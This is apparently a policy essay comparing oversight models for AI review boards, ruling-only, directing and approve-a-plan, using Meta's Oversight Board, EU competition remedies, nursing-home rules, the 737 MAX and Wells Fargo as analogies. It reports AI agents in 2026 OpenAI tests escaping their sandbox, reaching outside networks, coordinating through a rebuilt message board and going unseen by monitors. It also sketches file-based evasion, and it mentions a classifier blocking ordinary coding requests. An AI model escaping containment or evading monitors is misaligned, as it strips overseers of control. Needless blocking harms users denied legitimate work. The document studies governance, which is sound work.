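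The 2026 escapes at OpenAI are a harder test of the argument. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they had set up, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The developer plainly did not know its system well enough to repair it. Supporters of a board that only rules can reply that outsiders with less access would have been even less likely to find the right repair, and that a board could still have refused to let the tests restart. This reply is fair for a small board without technical staff, but it would be weaker for one with its own investigators, especially if they had seen another developer repair a similar fault.

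### Distance from the repair

If a board designs a new sandbox and later hears that an agent has escaped from it, the board can keep the restriction only by admitting that its design failed. Its members may find that hard, and the developer will point out that the design was theirs. Auditors have rules against checking their own work for a similar reason. The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta stop its human reviewers from deciding appeals against their own decisions. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* shows that the company was still assessing whether this was feasible in January 2026.

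### The suspension of Donald Trump

In its best-known case, the Oversight Board also had to decide whether to design a remedy itself. On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Donald Trump praised them in two Facebook posts. The company, now called Meta, removed the posts and blocked his accounts for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely". Two weeks later it referred the case to the Board, asking whether the indefinite suspension was right and how it should treat political leaders in general.

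In May 2021, the Board upheld the restriction in *Former President Trump's suspension* because the posts had seriously broken Facebook's rules at a time of continuing violence. But it rejected the open-ended penalty. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its published policies did not include indefinite suspension, and Facebook had no criteria for ending one.

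Facebook would probably have been glad to have the Board choose a new penalty, but the Board declined. It wrote that by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". It gave the company six months to choose and justify a penalty that reflected the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm, and that was consistent with Facebook's rules for severe violations. The case applies the argument from responsibility to a real company. It also adds a point missing from the nuclear texts, which is that a company may want its overseer to direct the fix because the overseer then takes the blame for an unpopular choice.

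A minority of the Board wanted the decision to include minimum criteria for restoring Trump's accounts. They said, for example, that Facebook should be satisfied that he had stopped making the kind of unfounded election fraud claims that had justified the suspension, and should try to get him to withdraw his praise for the rioters. The majority preferred to give guidance on reinstatement as a policy recommendation, which Facebook could refuse.

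Facebook replied within about a month. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, announced that Trump would be suspended for two years from January 7, 2021, under new rules for public figures in times of unrest (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). The company would then ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded, looking at signs such as violence and restrictions on peaceful assembly, and would extend the suspension if a serious risk remained. If Trump broke the rules again after returning, he would face quickly escalating penalties, up to permanent removal. Facebook also committed to carrying out 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected one and was still assessing two.

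Much of this followed the Board's advice, although the ruling bound Facebook only to choose a defined penalty and give reasons. The Board had recommended that Facebook check whether the risk had receded before a suspension ended, and impose another fixed term if it had not. It had also asked Facebook to explain its system of strikes and penalties, which Facebook then published.

In January 2023 Meta decided to let Trump return. Michigan Public (2023) quotes Clegg's judgement that the risk "has sufficiently receded", and reports that further violations could bring a new two-year suspension. Meta had written the test for lifting the restriction and then also decided that it was met. The Board's refusal to direct the remedy kept responsibility with Meta, but it also let Meta decide on Trump's return.

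The case also shows how much a ruling depends on information. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the questions it refused were about how the design of its News Feed had affected the spread of Trump's posts. The Board said these refusals made it hard to assess whether milder measures, taken earlier, would have been enough. It recommended that Facebook review its own part in the events leading to the riot, but could not order it to.

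The comparison with AI has limits. The restriction applied to Trump, while Facebook had to repair its rules on penalties. Its products stayed online in the meantime, so delay did it little harm. Choosing the length of a suspension also takes much less technical knowledge than repairing an AI agent, and the Board could have done it with little risk of error. The Board refused because it considered the decision Facebook's responsibility, so its refusal is weak evidence about whether outsiders can design technical fixes.

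### Binding rulings and advisory recommendations

Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts and accounts. It may reject the Board's policy recommendations, but it must reply publicly to each one within 60 days. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has kept both promises.

The share of recommendations that Meta carries out depends on who does the counting and what they count as carried out. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a headline figure of 74% of 317 recommendations, but this includes work in progress and things Meta says it already does. The report's own breakdown, from August 2025, is more useful.

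| Status on August 18, 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done the work or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

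Published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented about a fifth of the recommendations, and at least partially implemented about a third. The five-year review says, more loosely, that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. In its latest figures, from *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That 80% could include recommendations that Meta explored but did not implement.

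Some of the advice has still led to large changes. Meta began labelling AI-made or AI-altered content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it, and in 29 days that October users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone. But Meta can also refuse advice, and in May 2026 it turned down a recommendation to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. In January 2025 it announced an end to its fact-checking programme and looser rules on content without consulting the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that one of the Board's co-chairs called the changes a surprise. The Board has admitted to "frustrations" over its impact, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

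These figures are limited evidence against ruling-only boards. They show that Meta ignores much of what the Oversight Board recommends, but the Oversight Board has nothing to withhold while it waits for Meta to act. An AI review board could keep a model restricted until it was satisfied, so the developer would have a much stronger incentive to address the board's reasons than Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's advice. The events of January 2025 are more worrying for supporters of ruling-only boards. Once such a board has lifted a restriction, the developer could weaken the repaired safeguards without asking it, unless the charter lets the board reopen the case.

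### Whether the developer is left guessing

The main objection to a ruling-only board is that a refusal may not tell the developer what is wrong. A developer could submit a series of sensible repairs and learn from each refusal only that the board is still unsatisfied. This would waste time and might push the developer towards whatever it thinks the board wants to see. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the letter that took Fable 5 offline.

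Supporters reply that a board can give detailed reasons without prescribing a method. The Trump ruling did this fairly well. Facebook learned what was wrong with its penalty, but could still have complied by imposing either a six-month ban or a permanent one.

The Board gave more detailed advice in a later opinion, after Meta asked how it should extend Community Notes outside the United States. In this system, users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, the Board listed conditions under which Meta should leave a country out or delay the launch there, such as armed conflict, a repressive government or an approaching election, but did not tell Meta to halt the expansion. For the most dangerous factors, it recommended that Meta not introduce the system until it had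 shown that it could mitigate the risks. The Board left the method to Meta, which said in June 2026 that it would implement the recommendation in part.

The Board has also told Meta what proof it expects. Each of its recommendations on cross-check came with a "measure of implementation", usually a document or set of figures that Meta would have to supply. An AI review board could do the same for the agent that escaped. It might explain in its ruling that the agent reached an outside network through a software-download service in three test runs out of a thousand, that the developer's monitors missed all three, and that the board would want to see outside testers try and fail to repeat the escape. The developer could then close the service, filter its traffic or retrain the agent.

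This answers most of the objection, but it also moves the board closer to the compromise position, because a reason that includes the evidence needed to change the board's mind is hard to distinguish from an outcome condition. Supporters could keep the two positions separate by limiting the board to explaining what went wrong, but the developer would then have to guess what proof would be enough. Most supporters would probably do better to accept that a useful ruling contains at least an implied condition, and to insist only that the board not name the method.

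A board also can't give detailed reasons until somebody has found the cause. In May 2026, a board reviewing OpenAI's tests could perhaps have ruled that there was unexplained traffic on the network and that the tests must stop until OpenAI could explain it. OpenAI would have had to find the cause and the repair. A board with its own investigators might have found the cause sooner, and possibly the repair too. Under a strict ruling-only charter, it would then have to withhold the repair while the developer kept looking for one.

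## The case for a board that directs the fix

If a directing board's investigators found a repair, the board could order the developer to make it. Supporters argue that a developer told only to stop a harm will choose the cheapest change that might pass, and that users and the public suffer while the board and the developer argue over whether it is enough. They add that a board can more easily enforce an order to make a specific change, and can give the same order to every developer with the same fault. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may already have this power, but there is no public example of it ordering a particular repair.

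Most of the evidence therefore comes from other industries. Competition law is especially useful because the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, first let large technology companies choose their own fixes and later began to specify the measures itself.

### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Comparison services collect offers from online shops and rely on search engines for many of their visitors. *Antitrust* (2017), the Commission's press release, reports that Google placed its own service at or near the top of the page, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom after the practice began. Some rival sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic there, and up to 92% in Germany.

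The decision set an outcome condition, which gave Google 90 days to start treating rivals equally. Google had to position and display their services using the same processes and methods as for its own, but could choose how to do so. It had 60 days to tell the Commission what it was doing, and risked penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover if it failed to comply. The law firm Shearman & Sterling was surprised that the remedy was so loose, since Google had offered the Commission several packages of commitments during the seven-year investigation.

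Google chose to auction the boxes of product pictures at the top of its search page, all of which its own service had previously filled. Rivals could now bid for the boxes against Google's service, as Fortune (2018) describes. Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, an article from a law firm that has acted for Google's opponents, adds that Google moved its comparison website into a separate business unit. Rivals gained access to the boxes, but they had to pay Google for it.

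Whether this worked is still disputed. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, reported improving figures in 2018 (Ecommerce News, *EU*) and better ones in May 2019 (Foo, 2019). MediaPost cites research by the analytics company Searchmetrics. Twenty-five comparison services commissioned an analysis of 10.5 billion clicks, which Competition Policy International describes in *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*.

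| Period | Finding | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rivals' share of clicks rose from 2.5% in February to 6.1% later in the year | Reported alongside Vestager's remarks |
| May 2019 | 75% of queries showed at least one rival, and 40% of clicks went to a merchant hosted by a rival | Vestager |
| 2018 to 2022 | Google's share of UK shopping ads fell from 68% to 51% in 2019, then rose to 53% | Searchmetrics |
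| 2020 | Less than 1% of traffic through Google Shopping went to rival comparison sites | Rivals' study |

The 40% and the 1% measure different things. A shopper who clicks on a rival service's advertisement usually goes straight to the shop selling the product. Vestager's figure includes those clicks, while the study's includes only visits to the rival's own website. In May 2019 Vestager saw no case for finding that Google had broken the order. Richard Stables, the chief executive of Kelkoo, a British comparison service, replied in Malay Mail (2019) that there had been no meaningful change in the number of people using services other than Google's. By November Vestager also acknowledged that rival comparison services were still getting little traffic.

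ITPro's *Price comparison rivals blast Google’s “illegal conduct” in ongoing antitrust furore* reports that rivals also accused Google of filling the auction with fake comparison sites, some of them advertising agencies that had received incentives to pose as them. If they were right, the share of boxes held by nominal rivals could rise without much new competition.

As supporters of directing boards see it, the Commission asked for equal treatment and got the version that suited Google. Formal models of veto power predict a similar result. But a better outcome condition might also have helped. If the Commission had said in 2017 that it would judge the remedy by visits to rival sites, Google could still have chosen the method, and the two sides would have had less to argue about.

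The Commission also had less leverage than an AI review board would. Google's search engine stayed online throughout, so Google lost little while the argument continued.

### Measures written by the regulator

Bruegel (2026), a working paper from a Brussels think tank, concludes that the Commission and the US Justice Department tried for more than a decade to discipline Google's conduct in search, largely without success. It supports the Commission's newer power to issue specification decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that places duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A specification decision sets out the measures a gatekeeper must take to fulfil certain duties.

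The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) describes a procedure in which the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings within three months, publishes the proposed measures for comment, and should adopt a decision within six months of opening the case. The measures must be effective and proportionate. The decision is binding, but it does not find that the company broke the law and carries no fine. The Commission can therefore order a fix without first taking years to prove a violation, which is this law's strongest safeguard against delay.

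The first two specification decisions, in March 2025, concerned Apple. The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products work with the iPhone's features as effectively as its own products do. Apple had responded with a form on which developers could request access to a feature, and it decided each request itself. *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that developers could not see in advance which features were available and had no guarantee of a reply. *Biting into better interoperability* (Wavesblog, 2025), a competition researcher's reading of the decisions, quotes the Commission's worry that such a process leaves Apple in control of whether, when and how rivals get access, even though it may have reasons to refuse or delay. Supporters of a board that directs the fix raise the same concern in their argument about cheap fixes.

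One of the decisions keeps the request form but changes the process around it. Under the new rules listed in the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible, 40 to send a project plan, and then 6, 12 or 18 months to develop a solution, depending on its complexity. A developer who loses an internal appeal can take the dispute to an independent conciliator.

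Under the other decision, nine features don't go through the form. Apple must, for example, let other companies' smartwatches show and answer iPhone notifications, and let their headphones pair with an iPhone when brought close to it. Each feature has its own deadline, from the end of 2025 to June 2027. Some of the measures prescribe a method. For fast direct connections between devices, the Commission named an industry standard, Wi-Fi Aware 4.0, and the version of Apple's software that had to include it. Other measures require only a result, such as pairing that is as seamless as it is for Apple's own devices. The Commission thus prescribed methods only in some cases, and a board with the power to direct fixes could do the same.

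### Whether regulators design badly

Apple's objections are the best-documented case against directed fixes. In MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025), the company complains that the decisions "wrap us in red tape" and force it to give new features to competitors for free. It had assigned up to 500 engineers to comply with the law. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), published six months later, lists features it had delayed in Europe, including live translation through AirPods and a tool for using an iPhone from a Mac. Apple says it found no secure way to open the iPhone tool to other companies' devices, and complains that the Commission rejected the changes it suggested to protect users' data. It also objects to having to carry out the Commission's measures before a court has ruled on them.

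These are serious drawbacks if Apple describes them correctly, but outsiders cannot easily tell which features were technically hard to open and which Apple preferred to hold back. Apple had a strong interest in blaming the law for both. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone can use and change, had the opposite complaint. Its *DMA* (2025) criticises the final rules on access requests for weaker documentation duties and long deadlines.

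In reply, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said on the day of the decisions that the Commission was "simply implementing the law" and giving certainty to Apple and developers (quoted in MacRumors). The Commission could also defend the design of the measures by pointing to its consultation. It held numerous technical meetings with Apple and developers, and 63 outside contributors commented on the proposed measures for connected devices. It had specifically asked them whether the measures were feasible and the deadlines achievable, according to the European Commission (2024). Kirkwood reports that the Commission also said none of the measures on access requests would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

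This is a fairly good answer to the objection that regulators know too little to direct a fix. A regulator can learn a good deal about a system in six months if the company has to take part and its competitors are eager to correct it. An AI review board would find this harder, because few outsiders know a developer's test environment as well as headphone makers know Bluetooth.

The reply is weaker on priorities. Apple complained that the Commission did not accept privacy and security as valid reasons to refuse a request. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, partly supports this complaint. The Commission took the view that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as grounds for limiting access, but had accepted only the integrity of the device. It did allow some safeguards. For example, before sharing saved Wi-Fi passwords with other companies' devices,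 Apple may apply the same user permissions it applies to its own. But the Commission was designing for competition because the law required it to.

An AI review board could make the opposite mistake if its charter mentioned only safety. It might order a repair that worked but left the developer with a much less useful product. Users of Fable 5 had a similar complaint when its new classifier began to block ordinary coding requests. A charter could reduce this risk by requiring the board to choose the least burdensome fix that meets its safety standard, much as the DMA requires measures to be proportionate.

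Apple has challenged both decisions in court, arguing that the Commission exceeded its powers. In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's separate case over its gatekeeper status, but Engadget's *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe* reports that Apple's challenge over opening up the iPhone was still pending. No court has therefore settled how far the Commission may go in telling a company what engineering work to do.

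### Orders that a regulator can check

In January 2026 the Commission opened two more specification proceedings, this time against Google. Both ended in binding decisions on July 16, summarised in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The first requires Google to share search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. The Commission set out how to anonymise the data and how to calculate its price. The second requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, already uses. Users will be able to call up these assistants by voice and have them do things in other apps, such as book a taxi. They should start to see the changes in July 2027.

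The Android decision is useful evidence on enforcement because the Commission changed its approach between the April draft and the final text. The draft ordered Google to create or open an application programming interface (API), a fixed point of access that other companies' software can call, so that rivals could register their own wake words. The final decision requires only that rivals be able to register them. *Keeping the Gate* argues that the change makes cheating harder to detect. Anyone can call a documented API and compare what it does with what Google promised. Without one, Google can meet the requirement in various technical ways, and the Commission has to test whether rivals get what Gemini gets.

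The Commission also gave Google some control over who may use five of the most valuable features, including one that lets an assistant operate other apps on the user's behalf. Google may require assistants to pass a certification process first. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for the Commission to check than an API. According to the article, the most likely reason for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than watches and headphones. That could justify the change even if enforcement becomes harder. The measures have not yet taken effect, so the warning about enforcement is still a prediction.

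The same difference would arise with the AI agent that escaped from its test environment. An inspector could check fairly quickly whether the developer had disconnected its test machines from outside networks. Checking that the agent can no longer escape might take thousands of test runs, which could still miss a rare failure. A board with a small staff would therefore find the order to disconnect much easier to enforce. But a directing board would still have to test the result, because the developer could obey the order fully and still have an unsafe agent. The agent might, for example, learn to pass instructions through files that staff later copy to a connected machine.

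### Directed plans in American nursing homes

American rules on nursing homes provide for both kinds of fix. Homes that take payments from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, must meet federal standards, and state inspectors check that they do. When inspectors find a fault, the home ordinarily writes a plan of correction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) defines this as a plan that the home develops and the state agency or the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) approves.

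Regulators can also write the plan themselves. Section 488.424 of the same regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Directed plan of correction*, lets CMS, the state agency or a temporary manager draw up the plan and require the home to act within a set time. NursingHome411's *A Guide to Nursing Home Oversight & Enforcement* (2021) gives a faulty heating system as an example of when this may be appropriate. The regulator can name that repair without special knowledge of the home, and residents could suffer while the home drafted its own plan.

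The rules treat a directed plan as a mild measure and place it in the lowest of three categories of penalty, with state monitoring and compulsory staff training. The higher categories include fines, refusal of payment and the loss of the home's right to treat publicly insured patients. For a nursing home, losing its income is much worse than receiving instructions. An AI developer might also prefer an unwelcome instruction to another month offline, even though people in debates about AI often regard control over a company's engineering as the most intrusive power a board could have.

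In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS used directed plans on a much larger scale. According to LeadingAge Minnesota's *MDH Addresses Questions on Directed Plans of Correction to Nursing Homes*, it required one for every home cited for an infection-control fault at level D or above. Level D covers isolated faults that have not hurt anyone but could cause more than minimal harm. Many homes had similar weaknesses, and it made little sense for each to work out its own fix during an emergency.

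A home under a directed plan is still responsible for achieving compliance, and if it fails, the state may impose another penalty. This partly answers the worry that a developer could blame the board for a repair it ordered, although it covers only what the home owes the regulator, not whether an injured resident could sue.

The nursing-home rules are good evidence that regulators can prescribe fixes routinely, but they give little reason to think that homes repair faults better this way. A simple comparison of directed and ordinary plans would be misleading, because regulators choose directed plans for particular homes and faults. The effect of the 2020 policy is also hard to judge, because testing, visiting rules and later vaccines affected infections too.

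### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the clearest method for applying one fix to every product with the same fault. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. By law, nobody may operate an affected aircraft that does not comply.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash. When the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, it issued a directive requiring airlines to install new flight-control software, change some wiring, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers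 before returning it to service. The new software compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

The FAA made these repairs compulsory, but Boeing designed most of them. FAA engineers and pilots reviewed and tested the software, foreign regulators also examined it, and the FAA asked for public comments on a draft of the directive. The case supports letting a regulator order a specific fix, because a single order covered every aircraft and prevented airlines from choosing something cheaper, but it does not support having the regulator design the fix.

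An earlier directive on the same aircraft had failed. In November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Boeing had sent airlines similar instructions the day before and was still working on a software change. The MAX kept flying, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. Directing boards are supposed to prevent this kind of quick, cheap and inadequate fix.

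If a board gives every AI developer the same order, any mistake in it also affects all of them. If they all had to install the same classifier, for example, someone who found a way around it could use the technique on all their models. AI systems also differ more than aircraft of one type do, so a repair that works for one developer may fail for another. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic reported that many other models identified the same software flaws. A board with the power to direct fixes could have ordered the developers of all those models to block requests to find such flaws, but it would first have needed to establish that blocking them was worth the disruption to programmers.

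Aviation law has a partial remedy for this. An airline or manufacturer may propose a different way of complying with a directive, and the FAA can approve it if the alternative provides an acceptable level of safety. A review board could likewise order all developers to disconnect their test machines from outside networks, but let one keep a connection if it proved its own controls were just as safe.

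## The middle position: the developer proposes, the board sets conditions and approves

Under the middle position, the developer proposes a fix first, as American nursing homes do in ordinary plans of correction, and the board examines the plan before anyone carries it out. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator names a fix first, and the law then lets an airline propose its own way of complying.

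This arrangement leaves the engineering to the developer but lets the board stop a superficial or hopeless repair before the developer spends months on it. How well it works depends on how specific the board's conditions are allowed to be, and on what happens if the board keeps rejecting plans. Canadian judges, American bank supervisors and American prosecutors have handled these two problems differently.

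### The Mazzei case

The Supreme Court of Canada stated the middle position most carefully in *Mazzei v. British Columbia (Director of Adult Forensic Psychiatric Services)* (2006). A provincial Review Board oversees people found not criminally responsible for an offence because of a mental disorder. Under the law the Court applied, the Board had to release anyone who was not a significant threat to public safety. It could release others on conditions or order a hospital to hold them, and it had to choose the option that restricted them least. The Board therefore controlled the restriction, and the hospital provided the treatment that might make it unnecessary.

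Vernon Mazzei had been under this system or its predecessor since 1986, when a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity of several offences, including robbery and assault with a weapon. The Board had released him on conditions several times, and all but one release ended with his return to strict custody. At a hearing in April 2002, Mazzei, who is Indigenous, asked to attend a First Nations rehabilitation centre for his drug and alcohol addictions. His treatment team had filed its reports late, his supervising psychiatrist did not attend, and his case manager could not answer many of the Board's questions. The Board also heard that Mazzei was reluctant to cooperate with the team and had a history of escape attempts.

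The Board concluded that his treatment had reached an impasse. It kept him in hospital for up to four more months and imposed three conditions on the hospital's director:

- Review Mazzei's diagnosis, medication and programmes thoroughly, and work towards an approach that dealt with the impasse. The Court later described this as an independent evaluation.
- Give the Board an independent assessment of his risk to the public in light of the refocused treatment plan.
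- Make "assertive efforts" to enrol him in a culturally appropriate treatment programme.

The director appealed, arguing that the Board had no power over medical care, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal struck out all three conditions. The Supreme Court disagreed. By then, later orders had replaced the Board's, so the ruling made no practical difference to Mazzei, but the judges wanted to settle what Review Boards could do.

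They held that a Board can bind the hospital as well as the patient, because an order to detain someone would have no effect if staff were free to ignore it. A Board can also supervise treatment by making staff reconsider a diagnosis, explore alternatives and justify their position. But it cannot prescribe a treatment or require the hospital to provide one.

The first condition was the easiest to uphold because it made the director reconsider an approach that seemed to have failed but let him choose what came next. The Court accepted that the condition limited his ability to be the only judge of whether the hospital's treatment was working.

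The second condition was harder to justify, because it assumed the director would produce a new plan. The Court upheld it as a request for information. The patient and his doctors disagreed about the treatment and no longer seemed to trust each other, so the Board needed an independent opinion to judge how dangerous he was.

The third condition came closest to prescribing treatment. The Court read "assertive efforts" as a duty to investigate, for example by asking the programme whether Mazzei was likely to be eligible. If the director did this and still thought the programme unsuitable, the Board would have to accept his view unless it was unreasonable. The Board could not have ordered the director to enrol Mazzei, even with Mazzei's consent.

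The Court let a Board order the hospital to seriously consider a remedy, but not to use it. An AI review board with the same powers could require the developer to re-examine how its agent escaped, have outsiders assess the risk under a revised design, and look into disconnecting its test machines from outside networks. If the developer then reasonably explained why it was keeping a connection, the board could not order it to disconnect the machines.

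### Why the Court stopped short of prescription

One of the Court's reasons was constitutional. Canada's provinces govern health services, whereas the federal Parliament created the Review Boards under its power over criminal law, so a Board that prescribed treatment would have intruded on the provinces' authority. This reason doesn't generally apply to AI governance, where a legislature could give one body power over both restrictions and fixes.

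The Court also doubted that Boards had the expertise to prescribe treatment. Three members could decide a case by majority, and only one had to be a psychiatrist, so two people with no psychiatric training could have prescribed a treatment over the psychiatrist's objection. Appeal judges would have gained the same power, because they could make any order that the Board could have made.

This reason applies better to AI, though how well depends on who sits on the board. If the board wanted to redesign a sandbox, the objection would be strong against a panel of lawyers and former officials but weak against one made up mostly of security engineers. The point about appeals would hold either way, since a judge reviewing the engineers' order would probably know less about sandboxes than they did.

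Canadian law did allow compulsory treatment in one related situation. A court, though not a Review Board, could order up to 60 days of treatment to make an accused person fit to stand trial. The court could do this without the accused's consent, but only if whoever would be responsible for the treatment agreed. A directing board could similarly order a repair only if the engineer in charge of it agreed to carry it out. This would prevent some bad orders but also give the developer's staff a veto.

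The comparison between Mazzei and an AI system fails because Mazzei was a person with a right to liberty. The law required the least restrictive option because every unnecessary month in hospital was a serious wrong to him. A developer that cannot release a model loses money and its customers lose a useful product, but a board could reasonably accept a longer delay to get better evidence that the repair works.

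The other difference is that the hospital did not stand to profit from Mazzei's release. He and his doctors also disagreed in front of the Board, so its members heard more than one account of what had gone wrong. An AI developer carries out the repair and profits when the restriction ends, and there may be nobody else at the hearing who knows enough to point out that its plan is weak. Accepting any reasonable view is therefore riskier with a developer than with a hospital.

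A board could reduce this risk by making its own inquiries. In *R. v. LePage*, a November 2006 case summarised by the law firm Harper Grey, Ontario's Court of Appeal found that a Review Board had made a legal error by failing to recognise its inquisitorial role and consider looking further into the case. An AI board that relied entirely on the developer's account of its own plan would make a similar but less excusable mistake.

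### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a profit-seeking American bank, had to repair itself while under restriction. Its main scandal broke in 2016. Employees had created as many as 3.5 million accounts for customers who did not want them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and the supervisor of Wells Fargo's parent company, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and controls. The Fed's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), added that the company would replace four directors that year.

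The cap limited Wells Fargo's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, which the Washington Examiner's *Federal Reserve lifts asset cap placed on Wells Fargo* gives as about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still lend, take deposits and open accounts as long as it stayed under the limit.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out how the cap would end:

1. Within 60 days, Wells Fargo had to submit two plans, one to improve how its directors oversaw the company and one to improve how it managed compliance and operational risks.
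2. The Fed's regional bank in San Francisco had to find both plans "acceptable".
3. Wells Fargo had to adopt the approved plans within 10 days and carry them out. It could not change them without permission.
4. Outside experts, whom the Fed also had to find acceptable, had to review the improvements.
5. The Fed had to be satisfied with that review and confirm in writing that the company had met all the conditions.

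After the changes had become part of normal business, a second outside review would test whether they worked and would last. If progress was too slow, the Fed could add further limits.

Wells Fargo wrote the plans, but the Fed listed what they had to contain. Most items left the method open, such as the requirement that managers face appropriate consequences for breaking company policies. Other items were closer to a design. The Fed required the staff who managed compliance and operational risk to be independent of the business lines they watched, and to report separately to the chief risk officer and the board of directors. The plans became binding once approved, which went further than approval alone. Canadian Review Boards can do something similar on a small scale, by requiring a consenting patient to keep taking medication that the hospital has already chosen.

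### Why the cap lasted seven years

The order set a September 30, 2018 deadline for the first outside review, so the Fed seems to have expected Wells Fargo to make most of the changes within eight months. The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. After considering the outside assessments and completing one of its own, the Federal Reserve (2025) concluded that the company had met the conditions. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 5, 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it and noted that the work had taken nearly a decade.

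Much of the early delay came from Wells Fargo's plans. The Fed rejected parts of them in the summer of 2018, according to an unnamed source cited by the Los Angeles Times. Rucker (2018) reported in *Wells Fargo reform plans fail to satisfy Fed after scandals* that the Fed had also told the company it needed stronger checks on management. In March 2019 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, suggested to Congress that Wells Fargo had already made the governance changes the Fed wanted. A year later, the company still had no fully satisfactory plans for fixing the weaknesses the Fed had identified, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee.

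The Democratic staff blamed the company, finding that it had "repeatedly submitted materially incomplete plans" despite consistent feedback from the Fed. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee also found that it had routinely submitted incomplete plans and missed deadlines between 2016 and 2019, and that it lacked experts in risk management. The Hill's *House report says Wells Fargo misled lawmakers about regulatory failures* adds that two other federal regulators had repeatedly rejected its plans. Since staff of both parties and three regulators found the plans inadequate, the Fed was probably not being unreasonably strict.

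Supporters of a long cap can also point to what happened without one. From 2013 to 2017 the Fed sent Wells Fargo private letters about its weak risk management, and the company did not fix the problems. The Democratic staff found that even after the cap began, some of the company's leaders concentrated more on getting it lifted than on the weaknesses behind it. At a 2020 hearing of the House Financial Services Committee, a member cited notes from a May 2019 meeting with the Fed. According to the notes, a senior Wells Fargo executive said that a chief executive would not let the company add any new customers in its current state. When the cap ended, Fed governor Michael Barr credited the company's management and directors, along with "strict supervision holding the firm accountable", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

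There are good arguments on the other side. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the cap an unprecedented punishment, and a restriction that outlasts its first deadline by almost seven years can start to look like a penalty for past misconduct. The cap was also poorly aimed. It limited how far the problem could grow but left existing customers exposed, and in 2020 the Democratic staff believed the bank was still mistreating some of them. The cap may not have hurt the bank much at first either. According to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*, the bank ended 2018 with $1.895 trillion in assets, about 3% less than a year earlier, so it was not pressing against the limit, though it might have stayed below it on purpose.

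The case is good evidence that a supervisor can keep rejecting a powerful company's plans for years without writing them itself. It is weaker evidence that the cap caused the reforms, because Wells Fargo also replaced its chief executive and several directors, and other regulators had imposed their own orders.

An AI board could not wait nearly that long, because seven years is longer than the commercial life of any current AI model. The developer would abandon the model well before then and release a successor, perhaps with the same fault. If the board had restricted only the original model, it would have obtained no repair. But a developer whose model was completely offline would have much more reason than Wells Fargo to submit a good plan quickly.

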